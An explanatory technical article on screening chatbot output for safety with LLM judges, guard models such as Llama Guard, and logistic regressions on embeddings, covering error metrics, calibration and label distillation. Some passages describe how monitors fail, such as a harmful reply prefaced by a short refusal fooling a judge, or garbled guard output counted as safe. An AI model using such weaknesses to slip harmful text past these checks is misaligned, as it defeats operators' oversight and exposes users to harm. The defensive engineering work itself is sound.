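# Screening chatbot output for safety with small classifiers and guard models, and measuring their calibration

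## What does a moderation classifier do with a chatbot's output?

A moderation classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text breaks a written safety policy. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers alongside the large language model (LLM) that writes the answers, because LLMs still sometimes produce harmful text after safety training. The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. The operator separately decides what a flag triggers. The software can withhold the answer, stop it partway through, or send it to a person for review.

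### The policy

*Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced an early safety classifier built on an LLM, states that before building anything, an operator needs a taxonomy of risks, which become the classifier's classes, and guidelines that define the limit of acceptable output for each risk. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of such a limit. The company's chatbot should help with college chemistry homework but not help anyone synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both kinds of answer are about chemistry and share much of their vocabulary, so a classifier that has only learned to recognise the topic will get one of them wrong.

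Policies vary widely in size and content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 moderation systems, uses 11 categories of harm. The policy behind HaloGuard 2.0, a classifier from Astroware AI, has 2,940 subcategories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions a video game forum that might want to identify posts about cheating, which hardly any general safety policy covers. "Unsafe" therefore means unsafe under a particular policy, and an accuracy figure measured under one policy does not apply to another.

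Some answers are hard to label even with a policy to follow. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) labels an answer unsafe if it opens with a refusal but then gives the dangerous procedure. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test set of Chinese questions and answers, counts a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe because the harmful meaning still reaches the user. It also has a third label, "disputed", for answers the annotators could not settle on a label for. Most other test sets use only "safe" and "unsafe".

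### Classifying the prompt and classifying the response

A moderation classifier can judge what the user typed, which is called prompt classification, or what the chatbot wrote back, which is called response classification. For response classification, it normally sees the prompt as well. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for both tasks, in which the classifier first decides whether the text is safe or unsafe and then, if it is unsafe, names the category of harm.

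Classifying prompts and classifying responses can give opposite labels for the same conversation. A request for bomb-making instructions is an unsafe prompt, but a polite refusal is a safe response to it. An innocent question about pesticides can draw an answer that includes a synthesis route. To measure how far the labels diverge, Yang and colleagues put 538 risky queries to four LLMs. Between 0.93% and 3.35% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. When they disguised the queries in various ways, the share rose to between 11.68% and 30.05%. A prompt classifier that flagged all 538 direct queries would have been perfectly accurate on those prompts but nearly useless for finding the unsafe answers. Results on prompts are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier screens output, and much of the published research is on prompts.

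A response classifier often needs to see the prompt, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one that saw only the output, with a single classifier that evaluates the output in the context of the prompt. Human testers tried to break both systems. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The new classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, and the new system cost about 50% more to run, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement.

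A classifier that sees the prompt as well as the answer may learn to judge only the prompt. In the training data that Lenin and colleagues first used, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token (a word or a piece of one), so a classifier could do well on that data while ignoring the answer. To test whether theirs did this, they built pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. Their first version handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. This result comes from a vendor's report on its own product, though it is unflattering and concerns a version the company later corrected.

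### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

An operator can run the classifier while the chatbot is answering or on the logs later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers during the conversation, each to detect a particular type of harm. Microsoft does both. Its content filter checks prompts and completions as they pass through the service, and under a separate monitoring programme, authorised Microsoft employees may review flagged content afterwards and confirm or correct the classification.

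Real-time blocking is harder because chatbots show their answers word by word. If a classifier waits for the complete text, the user has already read the answer by the time it is scored. Holding the text back until then makes the chatbot feel slow. The remaining option is to score the answer as it is generated, but the classifier may then stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop an unsafe one too late. A single threshold also works badly, because one stray high score would end the conversation. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

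A classifier that reviews logs runs after users have seen the output, so it cannot block harmful text. But it has the whole text, nobody is waiting for the result, and the operator can process texts in large batches, which is far cheaper. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of one 8-billion-parameter guard model at 8.6 cents per 1,000 outputs when it handles them one at a time and 1.1 cents when it handles them in batches. A false alarm also does less damage in a log because it takes up a reviewer's time but does not interrupt a customer.

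### Judges, guard models and small classifiers

The most flexible classifier is a judge: a large general-purpose LLM that receives the written policy together with the text and returns a label. It needs no special training, and the operator can change the policy by editing a document. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for instance, presents ready-written policies for teenage users that a developer can paste in as prompts. (They are meant for gpt-oss-safeguard, an LLM that OpenAI trained for applying policies of this sort.)

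A guard model is a language model or text encoder trained specifically to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It is usually much smaller than a judge. Many guard models have a fixed policy, while some accept a new one from the operator.

A small classifier has only a few trained parameters. In the usual design, a separate neural network turns the text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents it. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts the sum into a score. The training labels typically come from a judge. The classifier is not given the policy and has to learn it from examples of safe and unsafe text, a limitation OpenAI notes for this older type of classifier in general.

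If the judge produces the labels anyway, the operator could in principle run it on every output, but this is expensive. In the *BELLS-O* measurements, GPT-5.2 acting as a judge took 1.12 seconds per output and cost 95 cents per 1,000. At ten million outputs a day, that comes to $9,500, against about $110 for the guard model in batches. Longer texts cost more. *Our Own Jev* (2026) is about coding sessions, not safety, but describes the same choice. A frontier LLM cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, and one pass over 148,000 sessions would have cost roughly $1,000 and taken roughly 73 hours. The paper also notes that labels drift as models, prompts and categories change, so the expense recurs.

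The price per call has fallen for some judges, and *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) lists judges that cost between 10 cents and $2 per 1,000 judgments on customer-service data. But companies that run their own safety models still need a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that its safety model, which reads a policy, used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. For some domains, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content to send to the larger model.

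### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe texts that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Calculating these measures requires a reference label for each text, usually from human annotators, that the evaluation treats as correct.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and that the classifier flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The share of outputs that are unsafe, here 2%, is the base rate. The table compares the classifier's results with those of a rule that never flags anything, and with the same classifier's results on a test set that is half unsafe.

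| | How to work it out | Classifier, 2% unsafe | Flag nothing, 2% unsafe | Same classifier, 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | count | 16 | 0 | 400 |
| Unsafe, missed | count | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe, flagged | count | 49 | 0 | 25 |
| Safe, passed | count | 931 | 980 | 475 |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all texts | 94.7% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate | safe flagged ÷ all safe | 5% | 0% | 5% |
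| Miss rate | unsafe missed ÷ all unsafe | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Precision | unsafe flagged ÷ all flagged | 24.6% | undefined | 94.1% |
| F1 | 2 × unsafe flagged ÷ (all flagged + all unsafe) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.36 | 0 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the least useful measure here. The rule that flags nothing scores more than three points higher than the classifier but catches no unsafe text. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes, as Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* when he tested a range of models on about 1,400 items from seven safety test sets. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, another general-purpose model, flagged 10% and missed 54%.

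Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The classifier has the same false-alarm and miss rates in the first and last columns, yet three in four of its flags are wrong in the first and about one in seventeen in the last. If only one output in 1,000 were unsafe, precision would fall to 1.6%. Most test sets have a high share of unsafe items, as in the last column. Hu balanced his so that a model could not score well by flagging everything, and in the output test of Waibl and colleagues 1,000 of the 1,300 items are harmful. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) states that the mix of classes in its moderation test does not mirror live traffic and that accuracy on the test is not an estimate of accuracy online. The 2% base rate in the example is, if anything, too high, because it falls within the range that Yang and colleagues found for direct queries that were all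 risky, and most chatbot queries are not risky.

Operators of real-time systems therefore aim for a false-alarm rate far below 5%. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrower task than general moderation.

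F1 combines precision with recall, the share of unsafe texts that the classifier catches (80% here). It doesn't count the 931 safe texts that were correctly let through, so the rule that flags nothing scores zero. Like precision, F1 changes with the share of unsafe texts, so the same classifier can score 0.38 or 0.86.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. In the example, the classifier flags 6.5% of the texts and the reference labels mark 2% as unsafe. Two labellers who flagged texts at random at those rates would agree on 91.8% of them. The classifier and the reference agree on 94.7%, which is 0.36 of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.36. Researchers also use kappa to check labels against each other. Hu had two LLM judges relabel 150 of his items, and their kappas with his labels were 0.89 and 0.87.

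Which errors are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. Hu writes the expected cost per text as (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the base rate and λ is the number of false alarms one miss is worth. The example classifier raises 49 false alarms to catch 16 unsafe texts, so by this formula it is better than doing nothing only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That is clearly true for instructions that could get someone killed, but it may not be for mild rudeness.

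### Ranking and probability

Every figure in the table is for one threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of how well the score itself ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. The curve plots the share of unsafe texts caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 16 catches and 49 false alarms in the example come from a single threshold, so they are compatible with any ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.99.

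A classifier's scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 turn out to be unsafe. A classifier can rank texts well without being calibrated, since halving every score changes the stated probabilities but leaves the texts in the same order. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their calibration study because the scores those services return cannot simply be taken as probabilities. Hu rescaled each general-purpose model's scores with one fitted number, which cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the order of the items.

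An operator whose staff can read 500 texts a day needs only the classifier's ranking, since staff can read the 500 highest-scoring texts. But if the operator wants to estimate how many unsafe answers went out last month by adding up the scores, the scores must be probabilities.

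## How is a logistic regression on embeddings trained from a judge's labels?

To train a logistic regression on embeddings, an operator has a judge label several thousand outputs once, then fits the classifier to reproduce those labels. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) distills a large guard model into a range of students small enough to run without a graphics processor.

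The neural network that computes the embeddings normally stays frozen, so training only fits the weights of the logistic regression. This works to the extent that safe and unsafe texts already lie in different regions of the embedding space. For each of three dangerous prompts, *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the embeddings of 1,024 responses from one LLM. The unsafe responses form clear clusters in two of the plots and overlap with the safe ones in the third. Three plots from one model are weak evidence, but they fit the usual experience that linear classifiers do fairly well but fail on borderline texts.

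### Finding enough unsafe outputs

The first step is to collect outputs for the judge to label, but a random sample of traffic contains few unsafe ones. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 20. Finding 1,000 would take about a million judgments, which would cost about $950 at the price Waibl and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2.

Operators can instead look where unsafe outputs are likely. They can run a crude filter over the logs, such as a keyword list or an older classifier, and send the highest-scoring texts to the judge. They can also give the chatbot risky prompts and collect the answers. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) did this with 509 handwritten prompts about harmful programming tasks. With either method, the training data lacks the kinds of unsafe text that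 the filter missed or that nobody thought to prompt for. Operators still need a random sample to learn what ordinary safe traffic looks like and to set the threshold later.

A second problem with mixing sources is that the classifier can separate safe from unsafe examples by recognising where they came from. This can happen if the unsafe examples all come from a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output) and the safe ones all come from customer logs. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a logistic regression on frozen embeddings to tell which of three public chat collections a conversation came from. It was right 94.2% of the time when the assistant's text was visible and 72.5% when it was hidden, against 33.3% for guessing. When they compared collections in pairs and matched them on topic, task, conversation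 length and the way users followed up, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. So each source should contribute both safe and unsafe examples, ideally in similar proportions.

### Writing the rubric and collecting the labels

The judge needs a rubric, which is the policy rewritten as labelling instructions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a typical one. The judge must read both the prompt and the response but classify only the response. The rubric lists 19 categories of harm, and a response counts as unsafe only if it actively provides, encourages or justifies something in one of them. Educational or preventive text is safe, and so is text that offers a legal alternative. The judge must output a single 1 or 0. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their judges needed an extensive description of each label but performed worse when the description became too long.

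Some rubrics ask the judge for more than one digit. The judge in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives a reason and a severity from 0 to 5, so an operator could later move the line between safe and unsafe without paying for new labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had GPT-5-Nano name the rule that an output broke, and used its answers to measure how well their classifiers handled a newly added policy clause. Whether to ask for a reason seems to depend on the judge. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested this on ratings of user satisfaction. A 14-billion-parameter model agreed best with human experts when it gave only a score, while the much larger Qwen3-Max did best when it gave a score followed by a reason.

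The rubric also has to cover responses that fit neither label. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) prompts its judges to count refusals and incoherent answers as safe. Judge outputs that the software cannot read also need a rule. In its evaluation, *SafeStart* (2026) counts them as safe, which did no harm because only one of 213,816 outputs from its guard model was unreadable. The same rule could be dangerous with a general-purpose judge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that some LLMs, such as Google's Gemma 2 family, refused to label responses that contained illicit material. Counting those refusals as safe would mislabel the texts that matter most for training the classifier.

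When a conversation has several turns, a label can apply to each answer or to the whole conversation. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) has the judge assess each answer with the conversation so far as context, and counts the whole conversation as unsafe if any answer is. A classifier that will score single answers should be trained on labels for single answers, because an unsafe conversation's label would also mark its harmless answers as unsafe.

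Labels can also change from one run to the next. Users can't turn off GPT-5-Nano's random sampling, so Sandoval and Topcu stored each label once and reused it in every experiment. *When Safety Speaks a Language* takes the majority vote of three different LLMs. With either method, people should label the test set, because a classifier tested on judge labels gets credit for repeating the judge's mistakes. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which is about the correctness of answers and not their safety, does this for one of its two models. GPT-4o mini labelled the training and validation data, and master's students labelled the test data. Human labelling is expensive, so a small sample should contain extra unsafe outputs, as in the human check of 185 responses in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026).

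### What to embed

The operator can embed the response alone or together with its prompt. If the judge saw both, embedding only the response can make some labels impossible to predict. *Follow the Gradient* notes that its judge may penalise a pair whose response looks harmless by itself. Al-Kaswan and colleagues put the prompt in front of the response because this improved their results. However, the classifier can then rely on the prompt and ignore the answer, as happened to Lenin and colleagues.

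A logistic regression cannot account for how the prompt and response interact if they are embedded separately and the two embeddings are then joined. Its score is one sum for the prompt plus another for the response, so "Sure, here is the recipe" would add the same amount whether the user had asked about bread or nerve gas. To capture the interaction, the embedding network has to read both texts together.

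A neural network produces a list of numbers for every token, and pooling turns these lists into one embedding. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common methods. Mean pooling averages the lists over all tokens and suits encoders, in which every token's list can depend on the whole text. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's list. It suits the models that chatbots use, in which each list depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last list can reflect the whole text.

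Mean pooling can hide a short dangerous passage. If 50 tokens of a 1,000-token answer contain the harmful instructions, they contribute 5% of the average. A long prompt can also dilute the answer. With 900 tokens of prompt and 100 of answer, 90% of the embedding comes from the prompt. Last-token pooling avoids this fixed dilution but relies on one position to carry information about the whole text. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trains classifiers that learn which tokens and layers of an LLM to use. They approached or matched strong guard models on two moderation test sets, but they need the model's internal activations, which a commercial embedding service does not provide.

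### Long answers

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and software often cuts off any text beyond it without warning. Sahoo and colleagues set the limit to 256 tokens, which is enough for most online comments but not for a chatbot's essay. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used embedding models that accept 8,192 tokens. They also tried SetFit, a method that trains the embedding network along with the classifier, but the versions their hardware could run accepted only 512 to 1,024 tokens. Many responses were far longer, and performance suffered.

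Keeping only the beginning of an answer works if harm shows early, but fails if the answer opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous procedure. Sun and colleagues cut out the middle of long conversations, which reduced the cost of reading them by about 64%. They report no loss of accuracy in judging satisfaction, but satisfaction probably depends on how a conversation ends, while a dangerous instruction can appear anywhere, including in the part that was cut.

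The safer method is to cut the answer into pieces, score each one, and combine the scores. Suppose an answer of 6,000 tokens makes 12 pieces, of which one scores 0.95 and the others 0.02. Averaging gives about 0.10, which mostly hides the harmful piece. Taking the maximum gives 0.95 and follows the same logic as the any-turn rule in *Beyond Binary Labels*, but it produces more false alarms on longer answers. If each safe piece independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a safe answer of 12 pieces has an 11.4% chance of being flagged. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the combined scores of whole answers.

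If the classifier is trained on pieces of an answer and each piece inherits the judge's unsafe label for the whole answer, 11 of the 12 pieces in this example are labelled wrongly. Having the judge label each piece is better but costs more.

### Splitting the data

The operator divides the labelled examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings and the threshold, and a test set for the final measurement. A random split can put nearly identical answers to the same prompt in both the training and test sets, which inflates the test score because the classifier has already seen much of the same text. Sandoval and Topcu kept all responses to a given prompt in the same set, with 45% of the data for training, 35% for validation and 20% for testing. Turns from one conversation also belong in the same set, for the same reason.

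A stricter method is to split by source, where the operator trains on all but one collection and tests on the one left out. Suh and Chang's classifier recognised its sources easily, so this is the best available check on whether a safety classifier has learned to detect harm or to recognise where the data came from.

### Fitting the weights

Before fitting, the software standardises the embedding. From each number it subtracts that dimension's average over the training set, and it divides the result by that dimension's standard deviation. This puts all dimensions on the same scale, so that the penalty described below treats them equally. Call the standardised embedding z. The classifier's score is

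p = sigmoid(w·z + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one for each dimension, w·z is the sum of each weight times the matching number in z, and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A 1,024-dimensional embedding needs 1,024 weights and one bias, so the classifier has 1,025 trained parameters.

The table works through one score for an imaginary embedding with three dimensions.

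| Dimension | Embedding | Training average | Standard deviation | Standardised (z) | Weight (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 2.6. Adding the bias of −2.0 gives 0.6. Sigmoid(0.6) is 0.65, so the classifier gives the text a 65% chance of being unsafe.

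The software finds good weights by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. The label y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one. The cross-entropy loss for one text is −ln(p) if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0. For the text in the table, the loss is 0.44 if the judge labelled it unsafe and 1.04 if the judge labelled it safe. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a score of 0.99 on a safe text.

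Each training step changes the weights in proportion to (y − p) × z. If the judge labelled the example text unsafe, y − p is 0.35, and a step of size 0.1 raises the first weight from 1.00 to 1.07, with smaller changes to the other weights and the bias. The text's score rises from 0.65 to 0.69. The software repeats these steps over all the training texts until the loss stops falling.

The full quantity it minimises, in the form that Sahoo and colleagues use but with the class weights written out, is

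(1/N) × Σ cᵢ × [−yᵢ ln(pᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … )

where N is the number of training texts and Σ adds up the loss over all of them. The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The classifier needs it because an embedding has so many dimensions. With 1,024 of them and fewer than 1,000 training texts, there is almost always a set of weights that separates the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty the weights would keep growing and every score would move towards 0 or 1. A larger λ gives smaller weights and more cautious scores. Sandoval and Topcu chose the strength of the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the best ROC-AUC on held-out data.

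The factor cᵢ is a class weight that makes up for the shortage of unsafe examples. A common choice is N divided by twice the number of texts with the same label. If 400 of 20,000 training texts are unsafe, each unsafe text gets a weight of 25 and each safe text a weight of 0.51, so both classes contribute equally to the loss. Without class weights, the classifier can reach a low loss by giving nearly every text a score around 0.02. With them, it behaves as if half of all texts were unsafe, so its scores are too high to use as probabilities on real traffic. In a balanced training set, like the 10,000 news-site comments that Sahoo and colleagues used, every weight is 1.

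An operator can also repeat or drop examples instead of weighting them. Sun and colleagues found that most of their satisfaction ratings were in the middle of the scale, so they removed some typical conversations and repeated unusual ones. Agreement with human experts, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of Cohen's kappa), was 0.796 with this step and 0.615 without it. Their ratings are not safety labels, but the result suggests that an uncorrected skew in the sample can greatly reduce agreement with human experts.

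### Choosing the threshold

The operator chooses the threshold on held-out texts, because the classifier separates its training texts better than it will separate new ones. To aim for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator scores the safe held-out texts and finds the value that only 1% of them exceed. These texts should come from ordinary traffic, because the enriched training sample contains far more borderline material and would give the wrong threshold for live use.

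Checking a strict error-rate target takes a lot of data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only two of 2,000 safe texts score above the threshold, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate by half. With 50,000 safe texts, 50 score above it, and one text changes the estimate by only 2%. The miss rate is even harder to measure because it is estimated from the unsafe texts in the held-out set, and random traffic contains very few.

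### A case with human labels: *Code Red!*

Al-Kaswan and colleagues give one of the fuller published accounts of the method on chatbot output, although their labels came from people rather than a judge. They tested how readily 70 LLMs would help with harmful programming tasks, using 509 prompts on 26 subjects in three groups: copyright, malware, and unfair or dangerous uses. They then selected 1,000 of the answers, balanced across models and subjects.

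Three of the researchers independently labelled every answer. They used four labels, in order of increasing harm: a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning, and an answer without one. The last two counted as harmful. The labellers agreed closely, with pairwise weighted kappas between 0.91 and 0.95, and the majority label became the reference label. Most disagreements arose because someone overlooked a short warning in a long answer, or because the line between a refusal and harmless information was unclear.

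The team used one of three OpenAI embedding models to embed each prompt together with its answer. They gave the embeddings to Auto-sklearn, a program that tries many kinds of classifier and combines the best. They trained on half of the answers, tested on the other half, and repeated this four times. The average kappa with the human labels was 0.822 for the largest embedding model, 0.820 for the smaller version and 0.805 for an older model. They chose the smaller version, which had produced the best single classifier, and used it to label the rest of the answers.

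A kappa of 0.82 from 500 training examples is impressive for four labels, though the researchers acknowledge that the classifier still fell short of the human labellers. The split was not grouped by prompt. The 1,000 answers came from at most 509 prompts, so many test answers probably shared a prompt with a training answer, which may have raised the kappa. The prompts were all harmful, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary programming questions. Auto-sklearn chose the classifier, so a plain logistic regression might do somewhat worse.

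The team had first tried using LLMs to do the labelling. Larger and more expensive models did better, and a Llama-based model from Perplexity did best, but none outperformed the embedding classifier. The researchers concluded that prompting was needlessly slow and expensive. They give no accuracy or cost figures for this comparison, and the models they tried are now several generations old. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from 500 examples of how these three people applied their labels, while the LLMs had only a description. The result supports training a small classifier once good labels exist, but it does not show that a current judge would do worse.

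### Regression at the scale of a whole service

*BoRP*, a paper from Alibaba, uses a closely related method to monitor a chatbot service. It predicts user satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than safety, but in both cases a prompted LLM is too expensive to run on every conversation.

An LLM reads the conversation and a satisfaction rubric twice, once with the score 1 filled in at the end and once with the score 5. The software records the model's internal activations at the last token each time and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which removes much of what the two have in common, such as the topic. A linear regression method called partial least squares then turns the difference into a score. It first compresses thousands of dimensions into five that vary most closely with the human ratings. Replacing it with a compression that ignores the ratings lowered alpha from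 0.796 to 0.552.

A large LLM proposed the training labels, and human experts checked and corrected them. On an internal set of 700 conversations, the version built on a 14-billion-parameter model reached an alpha of 0.796, against 0.733 for Qwen3-Max as a prompted judge. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.727 and was much cheaper. It processed 57,800 conversations an hour on one graphics processor, at $4 per 100,000 conversations. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would cost more than 169 times as much.

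A company made these measurements of its own system, using a small private data set. They show that a regression on a model's activations can run fast enough for a very large service. The system was built to measure broad differences in satisfaction, so the results don't show whether it would find rare unsafe answers.

### What the classifier learns from the judge

The classifier learns to predict the judge's labels, including the wrong ones. How much these errors matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those that shift the labels in no consistent direction, and systematic errors as those that recur predictably, such as always misjudging a certain topic.

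Random errors in the judge's labels largely cancel out during training. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses a linear classifier whose weights are the average of all training embeddings, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If the judge flips 10% of the labels at random, each embedding contributes on average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it should. The weights shrink by a fifth but keep their direction, so with enough data the decisions stay the same. Similarly, *Who Said What* (2017) found that replacing half of the training labels with random wrong ones raised the error rate of a neural network that reads handwritten digits only from 1.01% to 2.29%. A student model can therefore be more accurate than the teacher that labelled its training data. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) suggests that the student learns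 arbitrary mistakes slowly because they have no pattern that carries over from one example to the next.

This protection is weaker when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe and the judge mislabels 1% of all outputs at random. The judge then labels about 100 safe outputs as unsafe, ten times the number of truly unsafe outputs. The errors are still random, but the classifier needs far more data to learn to distinguish unsafe outputs from safe ones. This is another reason to enrich the sample with likely unsafe outputs before labelling.

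Judges make systematic errors, which do not cancel out. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged chatbot replies and showed them to eight automatic judges. Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. But when a harmful reply began with a short refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when a preface about a university course was added.

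A classifier trained on such labels could do worse than the judge that produced them. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that apologies correlate strongly with safety because real refusals are usually safe. Even with perfect labels, then, the classifier tends to learn that an apologetic opening is a sign of safety. If the judge also labels some harmful answers with such openings as safe, the classifier loses examples that would have weakened that association. The judge can at least read the rest of the answer, while the classifier only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values.

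Asking the judge several times helps little. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the share of changed verdicts fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. A stricter rubric, which told the same model to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, reduced that share to 1.7%. Combining different models should also help, since the refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini changed at most 3.5% of the verdicts of the other general-purpose LLMs.

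Sandoval and Topcu's experiment shows that a logistic regression can inherit its judge's disagreements with humans. They trained logistic regressions on GPT-5-Nano's labels, used them to correct the verdicts of three guard models on two data sets, and compared the corrected verdicts with human labels not used in training. In five of the six combinations of guard model and data set, agreement with the human labels moved towards the judge's level. This was an improvement for guard models that had started below that level. In two combinations the guard model had started above it, and the correction reduced its agreement with the human labels.

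## How does a dedicated guard model reach its verdict, and which designs lie in between?

Unlike a logistic regression on embeddings, a guard model receives at least an outline of the policy it enforces, because the operator's software includes a list of forbidden categories in its input along with the conversation. The guard model then generates text, like any other LLM, and the software converts that text into a flag.

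### From conversation to verdict

Meta's Llama Guard models are the usual example of dedicated guard models. Meta's original prompt format begins with an instruction to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages for unsafe content, followed by the list of categories, the conversation, and a description of the expected answer. To classify a prompt, the software names the user in the instruction and leaves out the chatbot's answer. To classify a response, it names the chatbot and includes both the prompt and the response.

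Meta's Llama Guard first generates "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds the codes of the categories the text violates. The model card for the current version, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, defines 14 categories. For an answer that explains how to launder money, the model should generate "unsafe" and then "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

Other guard models generate more than this. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that, when classifying a response, also adds a line stating whether the chatbot refused. The model's instruction includes the criteria for a refusal. An operator can use that line to track how often the chatbot refuses, without running a second classifier.

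The software still has to interpret the guard model's output. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard* 3 flags a text if the word "unsafe" appears anywhere in that output and passes it otherwise, so an empty or garbled output counts as safe. The wrapper returns the category codes but no score, so an operator using it cannot choose a threshold.

### Turning the verdict into a probability

The score exists inside the model even if the software discards it. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes the token more likely. Suppose that at the position of the verdict the logit is 4 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe". Renormalising means ignoring every other token and dividing the whole probability between these two:

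p(unsafe) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) = 0.88

Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12 and 10 would also give 0.88. The formula is the same as sigmoid(4 − 2).

Meta uses a slightly different figure. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, which reproduces Meta's model card, Meta takes the probability of the first generated token as the score and applies a threshold to it. That probability is calculated over the whole vocabulary. If the other tokens together added 10 to the denominator in the example, the score would be 54.6 / 72.0, or 0.76. A guard model is trained to answer with one of two words, so the other tokens normally get almost no weight and the two figures nearly agree. The figures can differ a lot for a general-purpose judge, which might begin its answer with "The" or "This".

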